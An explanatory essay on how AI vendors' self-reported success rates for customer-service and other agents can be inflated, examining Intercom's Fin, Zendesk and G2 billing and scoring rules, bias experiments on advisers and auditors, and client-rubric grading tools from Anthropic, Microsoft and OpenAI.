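# Conflicts of interest when the same company builds AI agents and grades them

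## How a company's interest can enter the grades it gives its own agents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools or company systems. For example, it might look up an order, issue a refund and write to the customer. The vendor is the company that sells the agent or the model inside it, and the client is the organisation that buys and uses it. Clients want to know how often an agent succeeds, but often the only figure they can find comes from the vendor. The vendor then has a conflict of interest, because it grades the agent and benefits from a high grade.

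Fin is a customer service agent that answers support questions by chat, email and phone. Its maker, formerly Intercom, is now also called Fin. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026), a company blog post from March, put Fin's average "resolution rate" across its customers at 67%. In June, Salesforce (2026) announced an agreement to buy the company for about $3.6 billion and wrote of agents "resolving on average 76% of support volume end-to-end", citing Fin's own website. There is no sign that anyone invented either number, but the same company built the agent, decided what counts as a resolution, counted the resolutions and published the average. Salesforce was about to own the product when it repeated the company's figure.

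### Six jobs behind one number

An evaluation takes six jobs, and different organisations can do them:

- building the system under test
- writing the criteria for success (a written list of them is a rubric)
- choosing the test cases
- scoring, where the grader may be a person, a program or an AI model
- publishing, which includes deciding what outsiders see and what explanation comes with it
- paying for the work

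A vendor that does all six jobs for its own engineers has good reason to grade its agents accurately, since a flattering score would hide the faults the engineers need to fix. A conflict of interest arises when the vendor gives the same score to a client, an investor or a regulator who will act on it. How serious the conflict is depends on which of the six jobs the vendor still does itself.

If the client writes the criteria and picks the cases but the vendor does the scoring, the vendor can favour its own agent mainly in borderline cases. If an outside firm does all three but the vendor decides what to publish, every score may be sound, but clients will still see mainly the good ones. If the vendor only pays the outside firm, the firm still has a reason to please the vendor so that it is hired again. Credit rating agencies face the same problem. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) gives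 an example from AI, in which Scale AI evaluated models from OpenAI and Cohere while both companies were its customers. The paper raises the risk that such an evaluator might tailor its criteria to favour certain models, but does not say that this happened.

Third-party evaluation, by an organisation that neither builds nor sells the system, takes some of the six jobs away from the vendor but may leave it with others. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) note in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that the boundary between developing an evaluation and conducting one is sometimes blurred. If a vendor designs a test and an outsider runs it, the vendor has still written the criteria.

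Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the companies that train the largest general-purpose models now largely control what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results.

### How a score rises without a false statement

A company's interest can usually affect a grade most through the definition of success. Fin counts a resolution when the customer confirms that the issue is solved "or doesn't follow up", according to its page comparing its best-performing client teams. Many silent customers did get their answer, but Fin also counts those who gave up or rang a shop instead. Fin's *AI Resolution Rate* calls the rate the most important metric for distinguishing genuine value from "deflecting customers into dead ends", yet a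 customer who reaches a dead end and leaves quietly raises it. Take 1,000 invented conversations in which 300 customers confirm a solution, 400 go silent and 300 ask for a person. The resolution rate is 70%. If a quarter of the silent customers left with their problem unsolved, the share of people helped is 60%, even though the resolution count is correct under Fin's definition.

A company can also change its definition of success. In the March post, Intercom widened the unit it charges for from resolutions to "outcomes", which include cases where Fin gathers information, takes some action and then hands over to a human as the client configured it to do. There is a fair argument for this, because some clients want a person to confirm a disputed transaction, and full automation would be the wrong target. But the change also lets the seller count more events as successes.

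A company's interest can also enter through the choice of which cases to count. Fin's comparison page gives three rates for each industry: involvement (the share of all customer conversations that the agent takes part in), resolution and automation. In every row, the automation rate equals the product of the other two to within about a tenth of a point, so the resolution rate must leave out conversations that never reached the agent. A client that sends its hardest questions straight to staff will therefore see the resolution rate rise even if the agent hasn't changed. The meaning of the 76% also depends on which conversations are counted. Intercom's *You need more than a support chatbot, you need Fin AI Agent* describes 76% as an average "resolution rate", whereas Salesforce's wording was a share of "support volume". If the figure is a resolution rate as the comparison page uses the term,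 an agent with 91% involvement, the page's average for the top ten teams, would resolve about 69% of all support volume.

A subtler problem is tuning the agent to the test. *Data-Centric Governance* (2023) contrasts AI evaluations with car crash tests, which are hard to cheat if the tester builds them properly. An AI developer can often get a high score on any given evaluation by training on the test data, so publishing the data ruins it as a test. A milder form of tuning involves no training. If a team adjusts its agent's instructions fifty times against the same 200 conversations and keeps whatever raises the score, some of the improvements will be real and others will fit only those conversations.

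Then there is the habit of reporting the best of several runs, whose effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a vendor builds five versions of an agent and each truly solves 70% of problems. The vendor tests each version on about 525 problems. Luck in the draw gives each score a standard deviation of 2 points, since √(0.7 × 0.3 / 525) is 0.02. The five scores scatter around 70 and the vendor reports the highest. For five independent draws from a normal distribution, the expected maximum lies 1.163 standard deviations above the mean, so

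expected reported score = 70 + 1.163 × 2 ≈ 72.3.

The inflation is about 2.3 points, from versions that are all equally good. The chance that the best of the five falls below the true 70 is one in 32. More versions make it worse, though slowly:

| Versions tested | Expected inflation, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 3.7 |

A rival whose agent truly solves 71% of problems, and who tests it once and reports the result, can expect to look worse than this vendor despite selling the better product. This calculation assumes that the noise in the five versions' scores is independent. If all five face the same problems, an easy batch raises all their scores together, and the expected overstatement in the winning score is smaller, about 1.6 points if the scores have a correlation of 0.5. Quadrupling the number of problems halves the overstatement. Retesting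 the winner on fresh problems removes it, because the expected score on the retest is 70%.

A company can also make its agent look better after testing by leaving out weaker results. The top ten software and technology teams on Fin's comparison page average a resolution rate of 98.2%, compared with the 67% that Intercom reported for all customers two months earlier. Fin clearly labels these teams as top performers, but a vendor is free to publish a top ten without a bottom ten, or to announce three tests its agent did well on and omit a fourth.

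### Bias without intent

A vendor could use any of these methods deliberately, but an honest one may also drift into them. Each involves a judgement call on which reasonable people differ, and there is good evidence that a conflict of interest can bias such calls. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) proposed a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often fail to notice how far a conflict has compromised them. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) provided experimental evidence.

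The most informative of the three experiments put 112 paid volunteers into groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and a human adviser acting as agent for each. All four read the same packet about a company, E-Settle. The advisers first gave their own side a public report on the company's value, where partisanship was expected. Then each wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see. They were told to give the most impartial figure they could, and they earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation. The panel, eight professors of accounting and finance, had valued the company at $14 million.

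The sellers' advisers privately valued it at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million, even though both groups had read the same pages and now had money at stake on the accuracy of their valuations. The gap persisted, with no significant difference, whether the researchers gave the advisers a flat fee, a share of the principal's gains or the hope of future business.

The volunteers knew that their role had affected their valuations, but they badly underestimated the effect. Sellers' advisers thought it had raised their valuations by $0.89 million. Their actual excess over the experts was $2.9 million according to the paper's text, although the averages it reports imply $3.6 million. Buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million, but they were $4.2 million too low.

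These participants were mostly young, with an average age of 24, and were playing a role for an afternoon without the threat of prosecution for fraud. The first experiment partly addresses this limitation because it used 139 working auditors from a Big Four accounting firm, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. They read five ambiguous accounting cases. Half were asked to imagine that the company itself had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second 21%. This difference appeared even though the auditors had ample warning about bias. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and had signed a consent form with the words "Auditor independence and bias" in its title.

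Moore and colleagues also raise the possibility that the advisers only wanted their private figures to match what they had just said in public. That would still be a concern for a vendor, whose staff also have public claims to live up to. None of the experiments involved software companies, where the effects are likely to differ in size but probably run in the same direction. An instruction to be impartial and a small reward for accuracy did not fix the problem in the experiments, and they probably would not fix it at a software company either.

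### The case for letting vendors test

None of this means that vendors should stop grading their own agents. They know more than anyone else about how the system works and where it tends to break. Kalkar and colleagues note that evaluation takes time and money and needs privileged data, logs and model access, most of which the developers hold. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research finding that black-box access, where the tester sees only what goes in and what comes out, is too little for many rigorous audits. (The same paper points out that developers decide who gets access and in what form, so part of the vendor's advantage is of its own making.)

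Vendors also see what happens after a test would have ended. Wang argues in *Why serious AI builders are skipping third-party evals* that outside scoring tools score single answers and miss the forgotten preference that makes a user leave weeks later, and that only a company close to its users can learn what "good" means to them. Wang co-founded an AI company and so has a stake in this conclusion, and the measures the article favours, engagement and retention, are ones a vendor earns money from. The point about access to long-run behaviour is still sound.

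Companies do test their own agents. Intercom tracks a monthly resolution rate for a product that more than 7,000 teams use, and an outside body probably couldn't do the same for every support agent on the market. Kalkar and colleagues accept that a developer's internal testing can sometimes be enough, depending on how the model is used. The same model might need independent verification when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues for independent evaluation, but it also calls several AI companies' published self-evaluations methodologically sophisticated and commendably transparent, and says regulators rarely have the expertise to design criteria themselves.

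### Why clients cannot simply mark the score down

A client can correct for a vendor's bias by subtracting from its reported score only if the client knows how large the bias is. Suppose two vendors report success rates of 76% and 70%, and each figure could be inflated by anything from 0 to 15 points. The first agent's true rate then lies between 61% and 76% and the second's between 55% and 70%, so the client cannot tell which is better. Applying the same discount to every vendor is worse because it penalizes honest ones. If a vendor tests once, on hard cases, and honestly reports 70%, an 8-point discount treats it as if it had scored 62%, which gives it a reason to inflate its score the next year too.

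A vendor's own figures can also be hard to compare over time. Intercom's chart in March showed Fin's average rate rising by 1% a month. At that pace, the rate would have risen from 67% to about 70% by June, but Salesforce gave it as 76% that month. Outsiders can't tell whether the agent improved faster than expected or the two figures cover different clients or conversations.

Asking the vendor to declare its bias is unlikely to work well, because sellers' advisers in the valuation experiment admitted to about a quarter of their bias and buyers' advisers to about 3%. If the vendor discloses its interest, a client can learn which way the score probably leans, but not by how much. Cain examined disclosure as a remedy in a Carnegie Mellon dissertation and found many shortcomings.

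Three safeguards instead try to change how scores are produced. With a client-defined rubric, the client writes the scoring criteria, whoever does the scoring. A contestable score is one that affected parties can inspect, challenge and have corrected by someone other than its author. Causal measurement estimates what the product changed, compared with what would have happened without it. It often relies on a holdout group, which is a set of cases that the tester randomly keeps away from the new product for comparison with the rest.

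A retailer using a support agent could apply all three. It could decide not to count a customer's silence as a success. It could pull a hundred conversations that the vendor had counted as resolved and send the doubtful ones to an outsider for rescoring. And it could send a random tenth of its customers straight to human staff, then compare how many people in each group had to write in again within a week. This comparison is worth making even if every counted resolution is genuine, because some of those customers would have been helped just as well without the agent.

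## Customer-service agents billed by the problems their vendor says they solved

When a vendor charges for each problem its agent solves, its count of solved problems also sets the client's bill. This is outcome-based pricing, in which the client pays for a defined result instead of for each employee who uses the software. Sierra, which sells customer service agents, argues in *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* that a vendor charging per employee loses revenue if its AI works well and the client needs fewer support staff, whereas a vendor charging per outcome earns more by solving more problems. Salesforce has also introduced pay-per-resolution pricing for its Help Agent, according to Salesforce Ben, a website about the company's products.

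This pricing shifts some risk to the vendor, which bears the cost of running the agent on problems it fails to solve. But the vendor can earn more either by solving more problems or by counting more of them as solved. Its counting rules determine how much it can do the latter. Intercom and Zendesk, which both sell support software, publish their rules.

### How Intercom counts a resolution

Intercom charges $0.99 for a resolution by chat or email, at most once per conversation. The count works like this:

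1. Fin answers a customer's question. A greeting or a clarifying question doesn't count as an answer, so Intercom charges nothing if the customer goes quiet after one of those.
2. If the customer writes something like "Ok thanks", Intercom records a confirmed resolution. If the customer leaves without asking for more help, it records an assumed resolution. Both cost the same.
3. If the customer asks a follow-up question or wants a person, Intercom records no resolution for that answer.
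4. If the customer later comes back to the same conversation for more help, Intercom deducts the resolution, even in a later billing period.

According to Intercom's help page, when a customer is frustrated with Fin's answer and leaves, that counts as an assumed resolution and the client pays. If Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a person, the client doesn't pay. Intercom therefore earns 99 cents when Fin misses the frustration and nothing when Fin detects it. To its credit, Intercom tells clients about this and suggests escalation rules that make Fin hand customers over sooner.

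Some less obvious cases also count as resolutions. Clients can have Fin collect information before it passes a customer to staff. If a customer asks for a person but stops replying when Fin requests those details, Intercom still charges for a resolution. This is hard to reconcile with its promise, on the same page, not to charge when a customer explicitly asks for a human at any point. On the phone, where an outcome costs $1.99, a call counts as resolved if the caller has received one answer, even if the call "is disconnected for any reason". A dropped call would therefore count, unless the caller had asked for a person or was being transferred.

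The most disputed case is when the client's own staff step in. *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* (bosbeest, 2025), a post on Intercom's user forum, describes this happening at the poster's company, which makes photography equipment for museums and theme parks, where a broken machine leaves annoyed visitors queuing. When staff saw Fin giving a stressed customer the wrong instructions, they replied at once, before the customer had asked for a person, and Intercom still charged for a resolution. During a server outage, staff wrote to all the affected customers, and the company paid about a dollar for each reply.

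Intercom has a reason for this rule, because if a staff reply cancelled the charge, a client could let Fin answer correctly, add a line of its own and never pay. The client gains from a low count and the vendor from a high one, so letting the client decide would only reverse the conflict of interest. Another forum user proposed a compromise in which staff could override the charge and Intercom would investigate accounts that did so unusually often. At an event on May 21, 2025, Intercom announced that conversations with a staff reply would no longer count. *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (bosbeest, 2025) records that Intercom employees had withdrawn this by early June, explaining that the presentation had described the billing wrongly. Intercom still charges in this case under its current rules.

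### From resolutions to outcomes

Intercom switched from billing for resolutions to billing for outcomes on March 12, 2026. For customer support, the main new charge is for the "Procedure handoff". A Procedure is a sequence of steps the client designs, for example to collect the details of a disputed payment. If the client has told Fin to end the Procedure by passing the case to a person, Intercom charges $0.99 once Fin does so. Intercom charges nothing if Fin hands over because it can't answer or because of a rule the client has set for its whole account.

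The charge can therefore depend on where the client put an instruction. "Send payment disputes to the billing team" costs the client 99 cents each time if it is in a Procedure and nothing if it is an account-wide escalation rule, although the customer may notice no difference.

Intercom did not change how it calculates its resolution rate. Handoffs add to the bill but not to the rate, and clients that don't use Procedures pay on the same basis as before. Two months later, Zendesk changed its own rules in roughly the opposite way.

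### Zendesk's narrower bill and wider rate

Zendesk waits 72 hours after an agent answers. If the customer hasn't asked for anything more by then, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the agent satisfactorily resolved the request. The client pays for conversations that pass, called "verified resolutions", but not for those that fail, called "contained resolutions". Zendesk's listing on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online shop for business software, gives a price of $1.50 per automated resolution.

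This billing rule is stricter than Intercom's because silence alone is not enough to trigger a charge. It's also less new than the May 2026 launch made it sound. Under the earlier rules, set out in Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, the company already charged for its advanced agents only after a check by a language model. For chat, that check came by default two hours after the customer's first message, so the new rule gives customers much longer to return and complain. Until May, Zendesk also charged for certain automatic replies, sent after software had sorted the incoming requests, if nobody wrote back within 72 hours. Zendesk deserves credit for these changes, because clients now pay for fewer doubtful cases.

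In the same release, Zendesk (2026) redefined the rate it reports to clients. It sorts every conversation into one of four groups. "Unassisted" conversations contain only small talk or system messages, and in an "assisted escalation" the agent contributes before a person finishes the job. The other two are contained and verified resolutions. Until May 18, the automated resolution rate was

verified ÷ (unassisted + escalated + contained + verified).

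Since then it has been

(contained + verified) ÷ (unassisted + escalated + contained + verified).

Take an invented client with 1,000 conversations:

| Status | Conversations | Success under old rate | Success under new rate | Billed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 100 | No | No | No |
| Escalated | 300 | No | No | No |
| Contained | 200 | No | Yes | No |
| Verified | 400 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

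The rate rises from 40% (400 of 1,000) to 60% (600 of 1,000), although the agent has given the same answers to the same people and the bill is still $600 at the listed price. The entire increase comes from conversations that Zendesk's own model did not confirm.

The reported rate rises by the percentage of all conversations that were contained, so the agents that fail the check most often gain most from the new definition. An agent with 100 verified and 500 contained conversations out of 1,000 would also report 60%, up from 10%.

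Zendesk published both formulas, warned clients that their rate might rise and shows the two kinds of resolution separately, so anyone can still work out the old figure. Managers can also use the wider rate to estimate how many conversations ended without staff, which helps them decide how many people to employ. Some contained conversations will have helped the customer even though the text gave the model too little evidence to tell. But the measure is still called a resolution rate, and it now includes cases without good evidence of a resolution.

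The change is harder to spot afterwards because Zendesk (2026) also applied the new statuses to past conversations, up to two years back. This is a sensible way to keep the chart consistent, but a manager who reported 40% to the board in April may now find 60% on the dashboard for the same month. Zendesk kept the old statuses available in data exports for six months, until around the start of December 2026.

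A lower price per resolution doesn't necessarily mean a lower bill. Suppose Fin had handled the invented client's 1,000 conversations and all 200 contained ones had ended with an answer followed by silence. Intercom would probably have counted 600 resolutions and charged $594. Its listed price is 34% below Zendesk's, but its bill would be only 1% lower. (Real bills also depend on discounts and on how many resolutions a plan includes.)

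### How often silence means a solved problem

Independent evidence on this question is thin, and the best of it concerns human agents. *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) studies customers who write a question while waiting for an agent and then never write again. Some read the agent's reply and have nothing more to say, while others leave before the agent arrives. Companies can't tell the two groups apart from timestamps, and to the best of the researchers' knowledge, all companies count both groups as served.

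At 17 companies, these ambiguous cases made up between 3% and 70% of conversations, with an average of 22%. For one American telecommunications company, the researchers also had the text of the ambiguous conversations. They read 650 of them and judged that 308 of the customers, or 47%, had left unserved. They then trained a classifier on labels like these and used it to estimate that customers left unserved in 51.8% of the company's ambiguous conversations from May 2017, which were 24.4% of its total. Adding these customers to the 5.1% the company already knew had abandoned the queue raised the estimated abandonment rate to 17.7%.

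The study shows that the same silence can follow two very different results, both of them common, and that reading the text helps to tell them apart. On a final test of 100 conversations, the classifier agreed with the human readers 91% of the time, which supports Zendesk's decision to check the text instead of relying on silence. But the study does not show that half of Fin's assumed resolutions are false. The telecom customers left because they had to wait, whereas Fin normally replies at once, so most people who go silent have at least had the chance to read an answer.

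An audit of the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) illustrates how counting people who leave silently can lower a resolution rate. *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, covers live chats with IRS staff in 2023 and 2024. The IRS left out people who gave up before reaching anyone. With them included, it had resolved 290,181 of 635,684 chats, or 46%. Without the 136,838 abandoned chats, the rate would be 58%.

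The data behind these percentages are poor. One report showed an employee handling 603 chats at once on a system that allows three, and "resolved" could mean that staff had referred the taxpayer to another department. No vendor was charging per chat, so an organization can produce a flattering count without a sales motive. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, which represents taxpayers within the IRS, has since argued that the agency's planned new measure must test whether taxpayers' issues were resolved, not merely whether taxpayers reached an agent or a bot.

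A few clients have checked Fin's resolution counts, and their findings disagree. Over four weeks, bosbeest's company had 40 conversations involving Fin, of which Intercom marked 16 as resolved. The poster read all 16 and concluded that Fin had not solved nine of them. That leaves seven in 40, or 17.5%, instead of the reported 40%. (The post gives 12.5%, which seems to be a slip.) A much larger client, whose team handles about 2,000 conversations a month, described its own audits in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, a thread started by evidueMaker (2026). Those audits typically found only a handful of conversations counted as resolved while the customer was still struggling.

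Both are forum posts by people who chose to write in, and the first covers an unusual business with complicated equipment. The second client attributed most of its wrong cases to customers who had ignored good advice or disliked a correct answer. Those cases would not be Fin's fault, but the customer would still have a problem. The true error rate probably varies a lot between clients.

Intercom's deduction for returning customers catches some errors, but only if the customer reopens the same conversation. Someone who reads a useless answer and phones three days later triggers no deduction, as evidueMaker pointed out. Zendesk's earlier rules likewise treated one person's visits through different channels as separate interactions. As one reply in the thread suggests, a client can find these customers by matching resolved conversations against later emails and calls from the same person, within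 72 hours and again within seven days, and then reading a sample to see which concern the same issue. This would find false resolutions, but the client would need a holdout group to learn how many customers would have managed without the agent.

### Contracts that negotiate the definition

A client with enough bargaining power may be able to change the definition of a solved problem before it signs. Sierra writes that it agrees on criteria for each outcome with the client upfront, and that in most cases it charges nothing if the agent has to pass a problem to a person. Its AWS Marketplace listing leaves the billing unit and the counting method to a private offer for each client. A retailer could, in principle, insist that a return counts as solved only when the refund has reached the customer's account.

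Sierra concludes that its incentives and the client's are aligned. Both want the agent to complete more tasks, but they want different decisions in borderline cases because one pays the other. A good definition reduces the number of borderline cases but can't eliminate them, and someone still has to apply it. The CX Foundation (2026), which writes about customer service, warns that a provider may not be able to track outcomes as the buyer defines them. If so, the vendor may end up billing for whatever its software can count, even under a carefully negotiated contract.

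Private terms also make comparison harder. Two Sierra clients with success rates of 70% may have agreed to quite different definitions of success, whereas Intercom publishes its definition, so anyone can examine its flaws.

### What makes a score contestable

If neither side can be trusted to settle borderline cases alone, the client needs a way to contest the count. This takes four things:

- access to the record, so that the client can see which conversations the vendor counted and why
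- a right to challenge a result, with an obligation on the vendor to respond
- a decider without a stake in the answer
- correction of similar cases, so that a successful challenge to one conversation also fixes others with the same error

At these prices, little works without the last of these. If an employee on $24 an hour needs ten minutes to find and report a wrong resolution, the client spends $4 to recover 99 cents, so hardly anyone would bother. A single ruling that staff corrections don't count as resolutions could be worth a great deal if it applied to every such conversation.

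Both vendors give clients fairly good access to the records behind their charges. Intercom lets clients open every conversation that led to a charge. Since May 2026, Zendesk (2026) has provided a table of the resolutions that count towards a client's usage, with the ticket number, the type of automation and the time, and it keeps the data for up to two years. The table doesn't explain why the language model judged a conversation to be resolved. Intercom's clients at least know why they were charged, because Intercom uses a mechanical rule.

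Neither company's published counting rules describe a procedure for disputing a single resolution, a deadline for an answer or an appeal, although individual contracts may add them. When bosbeest complained, Intercom's engineers replied courteously and at length, inviting the poster to send examples and saying that clients shouldn't pay for unresolved conversations. The help they offered was mainly with Fin's settings and documentation. One engineer suggested that the client could define a resolution by giving Fin guidance, but guidance only affects how Fin behaves and doesn't change what Intercom counts. A client can check its bill using a month's exported conversations, as a later post in bosbeest's thread explains, but it then has to take the result to the company that sent the bill.

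Intercom and Zendesk both have a financial stake in the resolutions they judge. Intercom applies its own rule. Zendesk promised that every resolution would be "independently verified", in the words of TechRadar's *Stop thinking of agents as software*, but the verifier is Zendesk's own evaluation model. The check may well be strict, and Zendesk gives up income each time a conversation fails it. But Zendesk also chooses the model, writes its instructions and sets its confidence threshold, and an AI judge can be biased. A check of the text also can't establish whether something happened outside the conversation. An agent may write that a refund is on its way, and the customer may leave content, even if the payment system never received the request.

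Vendors have a mixed record of correcting similar cases. Intercom's deduction is automatic and applies to every client, which is better than waiting for complaints, but it covers only one type of error. Zendesk's *Question about adjustments to my automated resolution usage* describes a broader correction. A technical fault had inflated the resolution counts in some accounts, and Zendesk fixed the data for all of them without waiting for clients to ask. It said that no invoice had been affected. It is therefore practical to correct a whole class of cases at once. So far, Zendesk has done this for a fault it identified itself, and it has published no way for a client to start the process.

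### Letting vendors challenge the test but not the score

G2, a software review site, tests customer service agents differently. It connects each vendor's product to a simulated company with a written policy and 38 working business tools, then gives every product the same 50 tasks. An agent earns five points for each task it passes and none for a failure. Language models judge the accuracy, relevance and policy compliance of the replies, but G2 reports those judgements separately from the main score. It also checks the simulated company's systems to see whether the required result happened. An agent that promised a refund but never issued it would fail this check, even if the simulated customer was satisfied.

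Before publication, vendors can report mistakes in how G2 set up their product. If a complaint is valid, G2 fixes the mistake and runs the test again. Vendors cannot change the scores. This process separates objections about setup from objections about the quality of the agent's answers, which billing disputes tend to mix up. A vendor's evidence about setup is valuable because it knows better than G2 whether its product was connected properly, but it has an obvious interest in having the agent's answers judged good enough.

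G2 builds none of the agents it tests, so it is better placed to judge agents' work than Intercom or Zendesk, though any income it has from the vendors would also matter. It captures a full transcript and a log of actions for each task, but it publishes only samples and keeps the full set of tasks private so that vendors can't tune their agents to it. The records behind a client's bill don't need the secrecy that a public benchmark does, because training an agent on last month's records wouldn't change what the client owes for that month.

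The review rule also has a weakness, because vendors have no reason to report mistakes in their favour. Suppose an agent should pass 35 of the 50 tasks, or 70%. Setup errors make it fail three tasks it should pass and pass three it should fail, so it still scores 70%. The vendor reports the three errors that lowered its score, G2 fixes them, and the score rises to 76%. The score is now less accurate, even though every correction was valid. Rivals would have a reason to look for the other three errors, but they would need to see the transcripts. G2's own staff could also check a random sample of passed tasks as carefully as the vendors check the failed ones.

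## Agent platforms where the client writes the rubric and the vendor supplies the grader

Intercom and Zendesk define what counts as a solved problem and also apply that definition. Some AI companies now sell agents, or tools for building them, that let the client write the definition instead, as a rubric of criteria. The vendor can then no longer choose a generous definition of success, but it usually still supplies the grader. This is typically an AI judge, a language model that reads the agent's work and decides whether it meets each criterion.

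### Outcomes: revising until the grader is satisfied

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers a feature called Outcomes to developers who run agents on its platform. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, it works like this:

1. The client describes the task and supplies a rubric, which is compulsory.
2. The agent produces a draft, such as a spreadsheet that values a company.
3. The platform starts a separate grader, which scores the draft on each criterion.
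4. If the draft falls short, the grader's explanation goes back to the agent, which revises the work.
5. The loop ends when the grader is satisfied or the agent runs out of attempts. The default limit is three and the maximum is 20.

The grader starts with a fresh context, so it reads the rubric and inspects the draft but has no access to the agent's reasoning. But it runs on the same model as the agent and has the same tools, as Nowicki and Bhat (2026) explain in *Outcomes*, a worked example on Anthropic's site. They warn that a grader will approve everything by default, and they advise clients to write criteria that require it to produce evidence.

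An agent had to write a one-page brief on the economics of fast chargers for electric cars. The grader rejected the first draft because it gave no figure for demand charges and cited a news article instead of a regulatory filing for the losses of EVgo, a charging company. The second draft cited a document on the regulator's website, but the grader rejected it too because the document was a press release that EVgo had filed there. The third draft passed. The first draft would probably have passed under a rubric that only required the brief to cover each topic.

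The grader seems to have missed an outdated figure, though. The rubric required the profit or loss from the operator's "most recent" annual or quarterly report. The run took place in May 2026, but the brief that passed gave EVgo's loss for 2024. A listed American company would normally have filed its 2025 annual report by then, along with several quarterly ones. The grader checked for the right kind of document but apparently not the right year. This was a published demonstration with a carefully written rubric, so similar mistakes are probably at least as common in everyday use.

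### Foundry: a pass mark that a broken rule can survive

Microsoft Foundry is a platform on which companies build and run agents. Microsoft's *Rubric evaluators (preview)* describes a tool that lets the client write a rubric or edit one that a language model generates from the agent's instructions. The client also picks the AI judge and the pass mark. The tool is still in preview, and Microsoft advises against using it in production.

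The judge marks each criterion from 1 to 5. The overall score is the weighted average of these marks, divided by five in Microsoft's examples. The default pass mark is 0.5. In one example, the rubric for an agent that takes restaurant bookings has six criteria with a total weight of 31: recognising what the customer wants (9), using the booking tool correctly (6), enforcing the restaurant's rules (5), gathering information (4), communicating clearly (2) and general quality (5).

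A customer asks for a table for 12, the restaurant's limit is eight, and the agent books it anyway. The judge gives the lowest mark for rules, tool use and general quality, and marks of 2 or 3 for everything else. The score is 0.35, a fail. But the agent did understand the request, and a different judge might have given full marks on the other three criteria. The score would then be

(9×5 + 6×1 + 5×1 + 4×5 + 2×5 + 5×1) ÷ (31×5) = 91 ÷ 155 ≈ 0.59,

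which is a pass at the default mark. If the judge took marks off only for the broken rule, the score would be 0.87. The client can raise the pass mark to 0.9, but only if it notices the problem.

Microsoft also publishes a table ranking models by how well they judge. Every model in it comes from OpenAI, in which Microsoft has invested billions of dollars. These may well be the best judges available, but the page doesn't include the test results behind the ranking. If a client follows the advice and its agent runs on an OpenAI model, OpenAI models will both run the agent and grade it.

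### Presence and the purchase of Promptfoo

OpenAI sells more closely managed agents. In July 2026, it launched Presence, which bundles agents for customer service and internal work with tools to test them (OpenAI, 2026). Before an agent goes live, it handles common requests and risky cases in simulated conversations, and graders check whether it reached the right outcome, followed policy and handed over to a person when it should have. After launch, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, studies real sessions and proposes changes for the client to test and approve.

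The client sets the agent's policies, but it doesn't define success alone. OpenAI says on its help page that its engineers, a partner firm or both work with the client on the success criteria, simulations and acceptance tests. The arrangements for each deployment also determine what the system logs and who can see the logs. A large bank can probably negotiate good terms, but outsiders can't check what it agreed to.

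A client that wanted a testing tool from outside the big AI companies could once have chosen Promptfoo, an open-source program that runs test cases against a model or agent and scores the results. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement to buy the company behind Promptfoo and build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for workplace agents. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool. They promised that it would remain open source and keep supporting other companies' models. In June, OpenAI (2026) said it was winding down its own Evals product and recommended Promptfoo instead.

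The purchase gives OpenAI control of a tool that clients can use to compare its models with its rivals'. The immediate danger is small because anyone can read the code, run it on their own machines and choose a judge from another company. Clients who move from Evals gain some independence, since Evals kept their results in OpenAI's dashboard. Over time, though, OpenAI will decide which features to prioritize and which judge the software uses by default, a setting many users will never change.

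Clients seem to be using vendors' evaluation tools more, even though agents that pass tests can still fail in use. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a VentureBeat survey in which use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% in July to 59% in August. The two months surveyed separate groups of volunteers, with 140 people in August, so part of the rise may be due to who answered. Among August respondents whose organisations test before launch, 61% had seen at least one agent or AI feature pass internal tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year.

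### What the client's rubric fixes

| | Outcomes | Presence | Foundry rubric evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Client | Client, with OpenAI or a partner | Client, who can start from a generated draft |
| Test cases | Client's own tasks | Agreed for each deployment | Client's data or live traffic |
| Grader model | Same model as the agent, in a grader Anthropic supplies | OpenAI models | Client's choice, from a ranked list of OpenAI models |
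| Pass mark | Grader decides when the work meets the rubric; client limits the attempts | Agreed for each deployment | Client; 0.5 by default |
| Logs | Client gets transcripts and explanations but not the grader's reasoning; transcripts stay until the client deletes them | Agreed for each deployment | Client gets a mark and a reason for each criterion; traces sit in Microsoft's monitoring service |

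In Outcomes and Foundry, the client defines success and chooses the cases, but the vendor's grader interprets the client's criteria. Anthropic's sample rubric for a company valuation requires growth assumptions to be "explicitly stated and reasonable". Anyone can check whether the agent stated them, but the grader has to judge whether they are reasonable. The vendor may also update the model that does the grading, and the same rubric could then produce different marks. OpenAI advises clients who move their tests to Promptfoo to recheck any AI grader before relying on it.

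Client-defined rubrics make vendors harder to compare, as do Sierra's private contracts. An average across all clients, like the one Intercom publishes for Fin, would mean very little.

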